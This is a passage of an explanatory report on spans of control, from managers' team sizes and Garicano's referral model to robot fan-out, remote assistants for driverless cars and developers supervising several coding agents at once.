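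A small top team can encourage delegation, just as a large one can. Cargill, a food company with more than 70 business units, had a leadership team of six. Its chief executive, Greg Page, kept the team too small to run daily affairs so that people lower down would have to take responsibility for them. For the same reason, Sears had once given its executives too many subordinates to supervise closely.

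More recent figures for chief executives are scarce. SaaStr's *The data on CEO span of control, broken down by company size*, which uses data from the company Pave, gives about five direct subordinates at small companies and 15 or more at large ones, though the number varies hugely among companies of similar size. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the famous extreme, has more than 60.

### Wider teams and engagement

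The data on managers in general are better. Harter reports that American managers had an average of 12.1 subordinates in 2025, nearly 50% more than in 2013, and that the latest increase came largely from a rise of two percentage points in the share of teams with 25 or more people. HR Brew's *Middle managers are feeling the pressure of flattened corporate structures* (2026) links the trend to cuts in middle management at companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a new applied AI engineering division at Meta with 50 employees for each manager.

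The usual argument for such ratios is that AI can schedule meetings, track projects and summarize performance reviews, so a company needs fewer people to coordinate the rest. That may be true of Meta's division, but AI cannot explain the whole trend. About two-thirds of the increase since 2013 had happened by 2024, and for much of that time managers had no AI tools that could do these things.

Harter plays down the importance of team size for engagement. Managers who spent less than 40% of their time on their own work were more engaged than average no matter how many people they supervised. Managers who spent more were less engaged, and their engagement fell further as their teams grew. Among employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week, about seven in ten were engaged, in small and large teams alike, compared with one in four of the others.

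These are survey answers, and engaged employees may be more inclined to call a conversation meaningful. Team size still matters, because feedback takes time. Harter suggests 15 to 30 minutes a week for each person, which is three to six hours for a team of twelve and 12.5 to 25 hours for a team of 50. A manager who spends 40% of a 40-hour week on other work has 24 hours left for feedback and everything else.

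Gallup also found that managers' engagement worldwide fell nine percentage points between 2022 and 2025, to 22%. Wider spans may have contributed, but so may cost cutting, rapid change at work and a weaker job market, all of which Harter lists among the pressures on American managers.

### Garicano's model of referred problems

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, asked how an organization should divide up knowledge that takes effort to acquire. If people could easily tell who knew the answer to a problem, they could go straight to that person, as someone with a faulty socket goes to an electrician. Often they can't tell, and then it is efficient for workers to learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest up to someone who specializes in the exceptions. In a law firm, for example, junior lawyers prepare most of the documents and partners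 deal with the difficult points.

The span follows from how the superior's time gets used up. Take the time a worker needs for one problem as the unit. If a worker refers a share p of problems, and each referral takes the superior a fraction h of that unit, each worker uses hp of the superior's time. A superior who does nothing but answer referrals can then have

n = 1/(hp)

subordinates.

Suppose each worker deals with one problem an hour and the superior needs half an hour to answer a referral (h = 0.5). If workers refer 10% of their problems, each uses an average of three minutes of the superior's time per hour, and the span is 1/(0.5 × 0.10) = 20. If they refer 1%, each uses an average of 18 seconds per hour, and the span is 200.

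This is the same arithmetic as the earlier formula for referrals per day, in different units, but it makes the effects of several determinants easier to see. Routine work lowers p because a few common problems make up most of the job, so a worker who has learned those rarely needs help. Competence lowers p because the worker can solve more of the problems that come up. Standardization can lower both p and the time each referral takes, since a worker may find the answer in a written procedure instead of asking, and a superior who knows the procedure can settle a referral faster.

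The time that referred problems take makes the differences between Woodward's factories less surprising. If the foremen had spent all their time on referrals, they could have given each of their 48 workers in mass production 75 seconds an hour, and each of their 13 workers in process production more than four and a half minutes.

In Garicano's model the company also chooses p, by deciding how much its workers should know. If one type of problem makes up 1% of the work, h is 0.5 and a superior earns twice as much as a worker, referring those problems costs the company 0.01 × 0.5 × 2, or 1% of a worker's pay. The company should teach workers to solve them only if the training, plus any higher pay that trained workers can ask for, costs less than that. The rarer a problem is, the less the company saves by teaching workers to solve it, so below some frequency it is cheaper to refer the problem.

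The formula does not account for delays. A superior with exactly 1/(hp) subordinates has no spare time, and referrals that arrive together have to wait, as they did in the operating rooms. The formula also leaves out coaching of the kind Gittell saw at Southwest, because nobody refers a problem that only a conversation after the event would reveal. A more serious problem arises when workers wrongly think they have solved a problem. They refer less, so p falls and the calculated span widens, even though the work has got worse.

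### Design software and intranets

Technology that makes it easier for workers to find things out lowers p and so widens the span. Technology that makes it easier to ask a superior lowers h, which by itself would also widen the span, but the company then chooses a higher p because asking has become more attractive. If h falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while p rises from 10% to 20%, the span stays at 20. If p rises to 30%, the span narrows to about 13.

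Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014) tested these predictions in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*. They illustrate the difference between the two technologies with nurses and ambassadors. A nurse with good access to medical information can now treat many patients who would once have had to see a doctor. A century ago, ambassadors could decide matters of war and peace because asking the government at home took too long, but now they mostly follow its instructions.

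In 2006 interviewers for Bloom and colleagues telephoned plant managers at manufacturing firms with 50 to 5,000 employees. They asked how many people reported directly to the manager, what the manager could decide without headquarters, and whether workers could set their own pace and divide up tasks. The researchers then matched the answers for about 1,000 firms in the United States and seven European countries with a marketing company's records of the firms' software.

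| Technology | What it makes cheaper | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Company-wide databases for orders, stocks, staff and finance | Information for plant managers | Plant managers decided more without headquarters |
| Software for computer-aided design and manufacturing | Information for workers | Workers decided more, and plant managers had wider spans |
| Internal networks (intranets) | Communication | Plant managers decided less; no clear effect on spans |

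Workers in firms with intranets also seemed to decide less, but the result was not statistically significant. The contrast between the technologies helps rule out other explanations, such as that computers mattered mainly because they helped colleagues coordinate. If that were so, intranets should have given plant managers more freedom, since they could have settled matters with one another without going through headquarters.

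The study's evidence about spans is its weakest. Bloom and colleagues calculated that if design software were 60% more common, the average plant manager's span would be 0.4% wider. For a manager with ten subordinates, that is 0.04 more subordinates. The effect is small partly because few firms had such software.

It is also only a correlation. Bloom and colleagues came closer to showing cause and effect for the databases. The leading supplier, SAP, has its headquarters in the German town of Walldorf, and firms nearby were more likely to use such databases, for reasons that probably had little to do with how the firms were organized. Plant managers closer to Walldorf also had more autonomy. The researchers had no comparable test for design software, so firms with wide spans may have adopted it for some other reason.

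Another difficulty is that the plant managers' direct subordinates were probably mostly department heads and supervisors, since the plants averaged 250 employees. The prediction concerns workers who bring their production problems to their manager, so a survey of first-line supervisors would have tested it more directly.

The results do fit the change at the top of large companies. Easier communication should move decisions upward, and the chief executives in Neilson and Wulf's study wanted to be closer to the details. But the model does not clearly predict how this affects their spans.

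### When workers have to check what AI has done

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses Garicano's approach to study AI. Its model divides a company into workers and experts. Problems are spread evenly from easy to hard. Each worker can solve those up to a certain difficulty, and the experts can solve them all. Without AI, the span is again one divided by the product of the share of problems referred and the time each referral takes.

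In the first of the four versions, AI takes over the easiest tasks. It makes mistakes that look like correct answers, so the company requires workers to check everything it produces. Checking takes less time than doing the task, but checking and then correcting a mistake takes longer. Workers can check only what they could have done themselves, so as AI takes on harder tasks, the company has to hire more knowledgeable workers.

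The table applies this version to a company that needs 100 workers without AI. A referral takes 50% as long as a task, a check 40% and a correction 80%, as in one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations. The 20% error rate is an assumption added for this example.

| Share of tasks AI does | Workers | Problems a worker can solve | Experts | Workers per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 41% | 29.7 | 3.4 |
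| 20% | 91 | 45% | 27.7 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 82 | 49% | 25.3 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 74 | 60% | 20.0 | 3.7 |
| 80% | 65 | 80% | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 60 | 90% | 5.0 | 12.1 |

The span narrows at first because AI takes over some of the workers' work, while the hard problems still reach the experts. Later it widens because the company has hired workers capable enough that they refer very few problems. If AI becomes capable and reliable enough, the company needs no separate experts, since every worker already knows everything an expert would.

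With these figures, the span at first narrows only slightly, from 3.37 workers per expert to about 3.25. The number of workers per expert is also an incomplete measure here, for the same reason as in Woodward's refineries. When AI does 40% of the tasks, each expert has slightly fewer workers but supports about 17% more output.

In the other three versions, AI helps workers with their tasks, answers their questions in place of an expert, or helps experts answer faster. Spans again narrow before they widen, but this time because the company can manage with less knowledgeable workers, who at first add more referrals than the AI prevents. Xu and colleagues therefore warn companies against removing senior people in advance, because the companies may be short of them when more work needs checking.

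Data on employment fit the early stage fairly well. Brynjolfsson and others, cited by Xu and colleagues, found that early-career employment fell by about 13% after 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while senior employment held steady or rose. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that companies that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9–10% within six quarters, mainly by hiring fewer people, and kept about as many senior staff as before. These data show a change in the mix of staff rather than in spans, because many senior employees supervise nobody. If all senior employees were supervisors, the cut in junior employment would narrow the average span by about a tenth.

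Junior jobs also fell more steeply, relative to senior ones, than in the table, where the number of workers falls by 9% and the number of experts by 7% when AI does 20% of the tasks. Different assumptions about time and pay could bring the model closer to the data. Real companies may also have used the savings to produce more, which isn't possible in the model.

Two assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that people check every output. A company that checked only a sample would need fewer and perhaps less knowledgeable workers, but would risk missing mistakes. The second is that AI starts with the tasks people find easiest. In research on consultants that Xu and colleagues cite, AI helped greatly with some tasks and lowered the quality of others, and which tasks it helped with did not depend simply on their difficulty.

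### A ceiling on the span

The formula sets no upper limit on the span. If p falls from 1% to 0.1%, the span rises from 200 to 2,000. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) examines what happens when part of the supervisory load cannot shrink.

In Farach's model, each subordinate takes a fraction of a manager's time. Most of that time goes to routine coordination, which AI can reduce. The rest, a fraction f of the manager's time, goes to decisions that still need a person. The span therefore cannot exceed 1/f, however good the AI becomes. Suppose each subordinate takes 10% of the manager's time before AI, and f is either 0 or 2%.

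| Reduction in routine time | Span if nothing is fixed | Span if each subordinate always takes 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 17 |
| 90% | 100 | 36 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 48 |
| Complete | No limit | 50 |

When part of the time each subordinate needs is fixed, most of the benefit comes early. Going from a 90% reduction to a 99% reduction then adds twelve subordinates, compared with 900 when none of the time is fixed. The ratio in Meta's division happens to equal the ceiling in this example, so a manager there who spent a 40-hour week entirely on subordinates would have 48 minutes for each. Harter's weekly conversation would also be part of the fixed time if it has to be with the manager.

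Farach gives the example of a newsroom, where AI can draft routine items but an editor still has to decide whether to run a contested story. The ceiling depends on decisions that have serious consequences and are hard to test beforehand. If a team can build two versions and compare them, a choice that once needed judgment needs only computing time, and f falls.

The size of f is an assumption, and nobody has measured it in a company. Farach cites a benchmark in which AI models chose correctly at 62% of decision points when the deciding evidence was already available, but at only 21% when finding it would take substantial further work. This is a reason to expect people to keep making some decisions for now, but the benchmark does not measure how many minutes those decisions take, and the figures may change quickly as the models improve.

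Farach also says researchers must decide which decisions belong in f before they look at spans. Otherwise they could explain any narrow span by pointing to decisions that needed a person, much as Urwick could explain any wide span by saying the work did not interlock.

The ceiling also disappears if the fixed time does not depend on the number of subordinates. An editor may have to make three difficult decisions a week about an investigation, whether four or eight reporters work on it. These decisions take time, but extra reporters don't add to them, so they cannot by themselves stop the span from growing as AI improves.

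Research on company hierarchies gives some support to the prediction that AI widens spans. Farach reports that Ewens and Giroud found, among more than 3,100 US public firms, that those that adopted AI reduced their layers of management. Babina and others found that firms that invested in AI became flatter, with proportionally fewer middle and senior employees. Babina's finding seems to contradict the loss of junior jobs that Xu and colleagues describe. Timing may partly explain this, because Babina's study appeared in 2023 and must mostly concern earlier kinds of AI, which did less of junior office staff's work.

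A company could also lose a layer without widening its managers' spans if it replaced enough workers with AI. With a span of four, 600 workers need five layers of supervisors, but 250 need only four. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to know who reports to whom, how many problems people refer and how long the answers take.

Farach suggests that each AI agent a person supervises may also take extra effort to monitor and to coordinate with the others, but considers this a separate question that needs its own test. Engineers had already made a similar calculation for robots. The number of robots one person can keep usefully at work, called fan-out, depends on how often each robot needs attention and for how long.

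## One operator supervising many robots and driverless cars

A robot that can work alone for a while leaves its operator free to attend to other robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich proposed a way to estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once. Their estimate starts from neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without human attention.

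Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, combined this with interaction time, which is how long a person must attend to a robot before leaving it alone again:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose a robot can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. During those 20 minutes the operator can attend to four other robots, so fan-out is 20/5 + 1 = 5. Each robot takes up 5 minutes in every 25, or a fifth of the operator's time. Garicano's formula for referred problems uses the same reasoning.

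The formula assumes that all the robots are alike and that their work does not interlock. For mixed teams, Crandall and his colleagues checked whether each robot could work alone long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. If one robot in a team of four can manage only 10 minutes and the other three need 5 minutes each, the team fails the test. (The test is a little too strict. If the other three can work alone for 20 minutes, the operator can cope by visiting the demanding robot more often than the rest.)

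### What neglect time and interaction time depend on

Neglect time depends partly on the performance standard the operator sets. A neglected robot usually becomes less effective over time, so a higher standard means returning to it sooner. Olsen and Goodrich also found that people who distrusted a robot stepped in earlier.

A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a simple robot that travels in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock. Slowing the robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but also delays its arrival at its destination. An operator could therefore run more robots without getting more done.

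Interaction time includes choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, deciding what it should do and giving the instruction. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots. Olsen and Goodrich thought that understanding each robot's situation was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were.

Software can choose which robot the operator helps next by picking the one that seems to need help most. This works badly if its measure of need is poor. For example, a robot with a broken wheel makes no progress, so the software may keep ranking it first even though the operator would do better to abandon it.

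### Adding the time robots spend waiting

The basic formula assumes that the operator turns to each robot as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time robots spend waiting, either because the operator is busy with another robot or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. The operator also needs time to recall the robot's situation, but Cummings and Mitchell counted that as part of interaction time. Their formula is

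fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If each robot in the example waits 5 minutes for attention, fan-out falls from five to 20/(5 + 5) + 1 = 3.

A simpler rule, keeping the operator busy no more than 70% of the time, gives the same answer here. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse above that level. In the example, three robots would keep the operator busy 60% of the time, four 80% and five 100%.

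To measure waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on missions against enemy air defenses. The drones followed a plan, but the operators had to change it when something unexpected happened, either seven or thirteen times in half an hour.

Most of the waiting came from problems that operators had not noticed. This kind of waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for drones queueing behind one another. Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed only when the operator was not working on anything else, so the drones mostly waited while the operator seemed to be free, whereas anesthesiologists' overlapping cases are delayed because the doctor is busy.

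The operators used four versions of the software. One showed the schedule as a table and another as a timeline. A third also recommended changes to prevent busy periods. The most automated version armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Including waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% even with that version, and by as much as 67% across the four.

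The version with recommendations caused the most trouble in the busier sessions. Operators became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones, and Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these operators were not controlling even four drones effectively. Only three people used each version, so this is weak evidence about which design is best, but it suggests that software meant to reduce operators' workload can also distract them.

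### Predicted and observed fan-out

Crandall and his colleagues had already tried to predict team performance from neglect and interaction times. They measured these times with one group of people, then asked 24 others to collect targets with three simulated robots. The predicted completion times were close to the actual ones in simple surroundings. In complex surroundings, teams that relied mainly on the less autonomous robots finished much sooner than predicted. Their operators had stationed the robots in different areas and waited for a target to appear near one of them, a strategy the model did not account for.

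Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested fan-out directly. In eight-minute sessions, twelve people sent simulated robots into a maze to retrieve objects. Each time a robot reached an object, the operator had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying something in a video. Any robots still in the maze when a session ended were lost.

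Each person worked with two, four, six and eight robots. The number of objects collected rose up to six robots and then leveled off, but teams of six or eight lost more robots than smaller teams. Crandall and Cummings put the observed fan-out at four to six, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object.

They then compared this with predictions from four methods. One, from Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, uses the average number of active robots.

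| Method | Predicted fan-out |
|---|---|
| Average number of active robots | Rose with the size of the team measured; about 4 from teams of eight |
| Neglect and interaction times | Rose with the size of the team measured; between 4 and 6 from teams of six or eight |
| The same, with waiting time | Fairly consistent, but too low |
| Robots' performance with and without attention | 3 from teams of two, four or eight; 5 from teams of six |

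The formula without waiting gave different answers because neglect time changed with the size of the team. People with only two robots had time to watch them closely and kept changing their routes. People with more robots gave broader instructions and left each robot alone for longer. An engineer who measures neglect time with two robots may therefore underestimate how many robots the same person could manage.

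The formula with waiting may underestimate how many robots one operator can supervise, because it counts each minute a robot waits as a minute of the operator's time. In the earlier example with three robots, each robot works for 20 minutes, waits for 5 and spends 5 with the operator. The operator therefore spends only 15 of every 30 minutes handling robots. Checking for problems takes up some of the remaining time, but perhaps not all of it.

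The time a robot waits for the operator also depends on the number of robots. A robot in a team of three usually waits less than one in a team of eight, so a waiting time measured in one team may be wrong for the other. Cummings and Mitchell meant their formula only as an upper limit, and it seems more useful for showing how much delays reduce the number of robots one operator can supervise than for choosing the size of a team.

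### One commander and a hundred vehicles

A span of four to six robots is close to the traditional span for army officers, but one operator can supervise many more when they don't have to direct each robot separately. The US military research agency DARPA tested this in its OFFSET program, in which swarms of small ground vehicles and drones searched mock towns at Army training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports one team's results from the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

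The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, and could not see the real vehicles. Before a mission, the team prepared a plan in several phases. During the mission, the commander started parts of the plan or chose a tactic and a place for it, such as surveillance of a particular building. Software called the dispatcher could pick suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles found their own routes, and drones with low batteries could swap with others automatically.

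Adams and her colleagues tested two trained commanders, who worked in shifts. According to Oregon State University, commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. To measure workload continuously, the researchers estimated its mental, physical, listening and speaking parts from recorded measurements and used values from a model for the visual part.

The estimates showed overload in about 390 of 12,181 usable readings, or 3.2%. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says that commanders crossed the threshold frequently but for only a few minutes at a time, and that they completed their missions. The low percentage is reassuring only if the overload did not come at critical moments, because a few minutes is a long time if several groups of vehicles are in trouble.

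Two commanders from the team that developed the system are also too few to show how well most people would do. The enemy consisted of printed tags and Bluetooth devices that could disable a vehicle in the exercise, so mistakes had far less serious consequences than they would in combat.

When a commander directs groups of vehicles, the span of control is the number of groups rather than the number of vehicles. Giving each of 100 vehicles one minute of attention an hour would take 100 minutes, but if the vehicles form ten groups that each need three minutes, the work takes half an hour. Choosing a tactic takes about as long for twenty vehicles as for five, so neglect time and interaction time now apply to the group.

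One picture of the commander's display shows six groups starting a mission. Counted by group, the commander's span is six, the top of Hamilton's range, and the dispatcher does some of the work that a layer of junior officers would do. But the dispatcher cannot judge whether an order still makes sense, as a lieutenant can, so in OFFSET the commander still had to do that.

Grouping works only if individual vehicles rarely need the commander, who would otherwise soon be back to supervising them one at a time. When the enemy disabled a ground vehicle, it drove itself to a medic, and a disabled drone flew back to the launch area. The vehicles were also fairly cheap, at about $750 to $3,900 each, so a mission could continue without some of them.

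The vehicles also carried out tactics that the commander already knew. AI agents that choose their own methods may be harder to supervise. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) expect such agents to increase the supervisory load because systems that adapt and delegate tasks to one another are harder for operators to understand, but they did not test this.

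### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Companies that run driverless cars employ people who help the cars remotely. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of these companies how this works. Their replies describe one of the widest spans in regular use.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time that February for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. The number of cars on the road per assistant must be lower, since some of the fleet is always charging or being cleaned. Waymo treats its own ratio as confidential.

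The company also provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Keeping seventy people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. The arrangement works only because most of each ride needs no human attention.

The vehicle normally initiates contact. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Markey that its specialists respond when a truck requests support, for example at an unusual road closure. Waymo wrote in its letter that its assistants do not watch particular cars. When a car sends a request, an available assistant answers, usually within seconds, and then returns to the pool. Tesla's passengers can also request help.

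This arrangement avoids much of the waiting that Cummings and Mitchell measured, because the operator does not have to notice the problem. But it relies on the car to detect when it needs help. If a car misclassifies a situation as one it can handle, nobody may find out until something goes wrong.

Assistants mostly give advice. They may answer a question about the scene, approve the car's plan or suggest a path around an obstacle, but the car's software decides whether it is safe to proceed. Tesla gives its assistants more authority. According to its letter, they can change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it directly at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but nobody had used it outside training.

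Waymo also limits assistants to the kinds of request they have passed tests for, and has a separate team of senior staff in the United States deal with collisions and the police. Short, standardized requests make a wide span much easier, and an assistant who never has to handle a crash can answer them faster.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants help, so nobody outside the companies can calculate the fan-out. Waymo did say that requests per mile had fallen and that its cars settle the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and only 6% now. This suggests that its cars have become better at avoiding obstacles, but the change in share does not show how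 much the total number of interactions fell.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also reports that federal investigators found a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The car could have rejected the advice but did not. A quick answer shortens interaction time and raises fan-out even when it is wrong, so a company also has to measure mistakes before it assigns more cars to each assistant.

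### When many cars need help at once

Sharing assistants among cars makes a wide span safer as long as requests arrive independently. Suppose each car needs help 1% of the time. If each assistant had 43 assigned cars, two or more of those cars would need help at once about 7% of the time. If 70 assistants shared 3,000 cars, an average of 30 cars would need help at any moment, and the number would almost never exceed 70. The real advantage is smaller because not every assistant can take every kind of request.

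The calculation fails if one event affects many cars at once, a risk that the average of 43 cars per assistant does not reflect. A power cut that turns off a city's traffic lights could leave hundreds of cars needing help within the same minute. If 600 cars needed help at once and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants would need more than four minutes to answer them all, even if they did nothing else.

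Zoox says in its letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are and can bring in more staff, transfer requests to another center or reduce the number of robotaxis available. These measures should work well when demand rises gradually, but they help less in the first few minutes of a sudden surge, when the cars are already on the road and extra staff have yet to log in.

Driverless vehicles need a safe way to wait for an operator's help. Aurora's trucks are designed to pull off the freeway if nobody answers, and Motional's cars stay stopped until help comes, if necessary from someone sent to the scene. Stopping protects the passengers in a single car, but if many cars stop in the same few streets, they could block one another and create new requests for help.

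## Developers running several coding agents at once

A coding agent may spend several minutes or longer on a task such as fixing a bug, and many developers use that time to start another agent on a different task. Like the robot operators, they supervise machines that work alone for a while and then need attention. But checking a change to a program usually takes longer than giving a robot its next destination, so how many agents one developer can supervise depends heavily on how much of the agents' work they check.

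### One person's working cycle

Suppose a developer has three tickets, which are written requests for changes to a program. One asks for an export button, one for a fix to a bug in saving files, and one for tests of the saving feature. The developer first has to decide which tickets agents can work on at the same time. If the button and the bug fix require changes to the same file, two agents could make conflicting edits, so it is safer to do one after the other. The tests may also have to wait, because they depend on how the program behaves after the fix.

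The developer then briefs each agent on the relevant files, the constraints and what counts as finished. Each agent usually gets its own copy of the code, so that its half-finished changes don't interfere with another's. While the agents work, the developer can prepare the next task, but an agent may interrupt with a question, such as whether to skip a damaged record or cancel the whole import. When an agent finishes, the developer reviews the result, asks for corrections and merges the change into the main version. On many teams the change first becomes a pull request, a proposal that a colleague can inspect before anyone merges it.

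In June 2026, Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 researchers, engineers and interns at Microsoft who regularly ran several agents at once (*ParallelPilot*, 2026). Eleven of them divided up the work so that no agent would touch another's output. One had found that when agents worked on overlapping parts of the same code, reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks one at a time would have. Graicunas exempted separate work from his limit on spans, and these developers try to create that separation.

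Most of the interviewees arranged their screens so they could see every session at a glance. They still often missed questions and errors, which left agents idle, much as drones had waited when their operators didn't notice a problem. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says the number of decisions people must make is what limits parallel work. It compares three sessions that ask frequent questions to three colleagues interrupting at once.

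### How many agents people run

Eight of the 14 interviewees usually worked with three sessions at once, and most of the group worked with two to four. Their personal maximums ranged from three to eight, though one person also used a cloud service to assign small, isolated problems to 20 sessions.

The speed of the agents helps explain these numbers. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Codex, OpenAI's. An agent took 4.3 minutes on average to complete a request. By the basic fan-out formula, a developer who keeps three such agents busy has 4.3/2 minutes, or a little over two minutes, to read each result and write the next request. With eight agents the developer has 37 seconds, and with 20 only 14 seconds. Anyone who runs 20 agents must therefore give them much longer tasks, let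 them wait or leave most of their output unread. (The average conceals a few very long requests, so these times are rough.)

Some people run far more agent work than the interviewees did. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that, by June 2026, the company's employees at the 99th percentile of Codex use regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day. That amounts to seven or eight agents working nonstop for eight hours, or two or three working around the clock. These are the heaviest users at the company that makes Codex, and the figure doesn't show how much of the work anyone checked.

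Agents' pull requests also often overlap in public projects on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's. But a pull request stays open while it waits for a reviewer, so many of the agents had probably finished working. The overlap was also concentrated in certain projects, and about 60% had none.

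### The ParallelPilot trial

Long and colleagues built a tool called ParallelPilot to help with planning and monitoring. Its planning screen identifies tickets that involve the same file or depend on one another, and suggests which agent should do what. The tool also keeps a summary of each session, and a dashboard shows which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer.

Sixteen developers, nearly all fairly new to running agents in parallel, tried ParallelPilot in August 2026. Each had 20 minutes to complete six tickets for one small app with the tool and another 20 minutes to complete six for a different app without it. Half used the tool first. Each set included two tickets that required changes to the same file and two that had to be done in order.

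| Measure (averages) | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Effort of keeping track of agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when an agent had finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
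| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 (not significant) |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 (not significant) |

Developers completed 63% more tickets per minute with ParallelPilot than without it, and ran about one more agent at their peak. The extra agent is weaker evidence of a wider span than it seems, because ParallelPilot proposes three agents by default, while developers working without it had to choose a number themselves.

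Other features of the trial could have made the gain look larger or smaller than it was. Before using ParallelPilot, participants watched a five-minute video about supervising parallel agents, so some of the improvement may have come from the video's advice. Six of the eight who used the tool first said they later applied what they had learned when working without it, which would have narrowed the difference. With the tool, 14 of the 16 participants completed all six tickets, compared with eight without it, so a longer list might have shown a larger gain.

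With ParallelPilot, people noticed sooner when an agent needed help, but they did not feel much better able to help it. When asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot, and three chose working without it. Some said that keeping track of the sessions on their own had helped them remember what each agent was doing. One compared the change to an engineer becoming a manager, who thinks more about goals and knows fewer of the details needed to step in.

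The trial's most important limit is that participants did not have to review or merge code. Long and colleagues checked that the completed tickets matched real changes in the code, but did not measure how accurately the developers judged the agents' work. The trial therefore shows how many agents a developer can keep busy for 20 minutes, but the same developer might not be able to check the work of that many.

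### The "brain fry" survey

A survey of 1,488 full-time US workers, which Boston Consulting Group published in March 2026, also seems to point to a limit of about three. Workers said they were more productive when they used up to three AI tools, but self-reported productivity fell sharply among those who used four or more (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘AI brain fry’ is real*).

BCG's figure probably matches the three sessions in Long and colleagues' interviews by coincidence, because BCG counted tools rather than agents. A developer running ten Codex agents is using one tool, while an office worker who switches between a chatbot, a transcription service, an image generator and a writing assistant is using four and may not be supervising any agents.

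The survey also can't show that a fourth tool makes anyone less productive. People with chaotic jobs may try more tools because they are already falling behind, and companies that push many tools on their staff may be badly run in other ways. The survey did not measure what people produced, either.

Its results on oversight are more relevant to span of control. Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* reports that 14% of AI users said they had experienced "brain fry", meaning mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond their cognitive capacity. The people most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents, so this result also combines two different situations. Respondents also had to judge what had caused their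 fatigue, which is hard in a demanding job.

BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* links brain fry to more errors and a greater intention to quit. About a third (34%) of workers who reported it intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the others. Workers reported less brain fry where managers provided training and support, so the number of tools is at most part of the explanation.

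### Why faster agents may not widen the span

While it is writing, a single coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex produces text six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, Claude Code typically produced 46.8 tokens a second and Codex 33.9, where a token is about three-quarters of an English word. Long and colleagues compare these speeds with an average adult reading speed of about 5.3 tokens a second.

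Agents also spend time running tests and waiting for other programs, but these pauses are too short for a reader to catch up. Dividing the total output in Zhu and colleagues' data by the number of requests gives about 4,800 tokens per request. Reading that much would take 15 minutes, more than three times as long as the agent took to complete the request. Someone who read everything could not keep up with even one agent that worked continuously.

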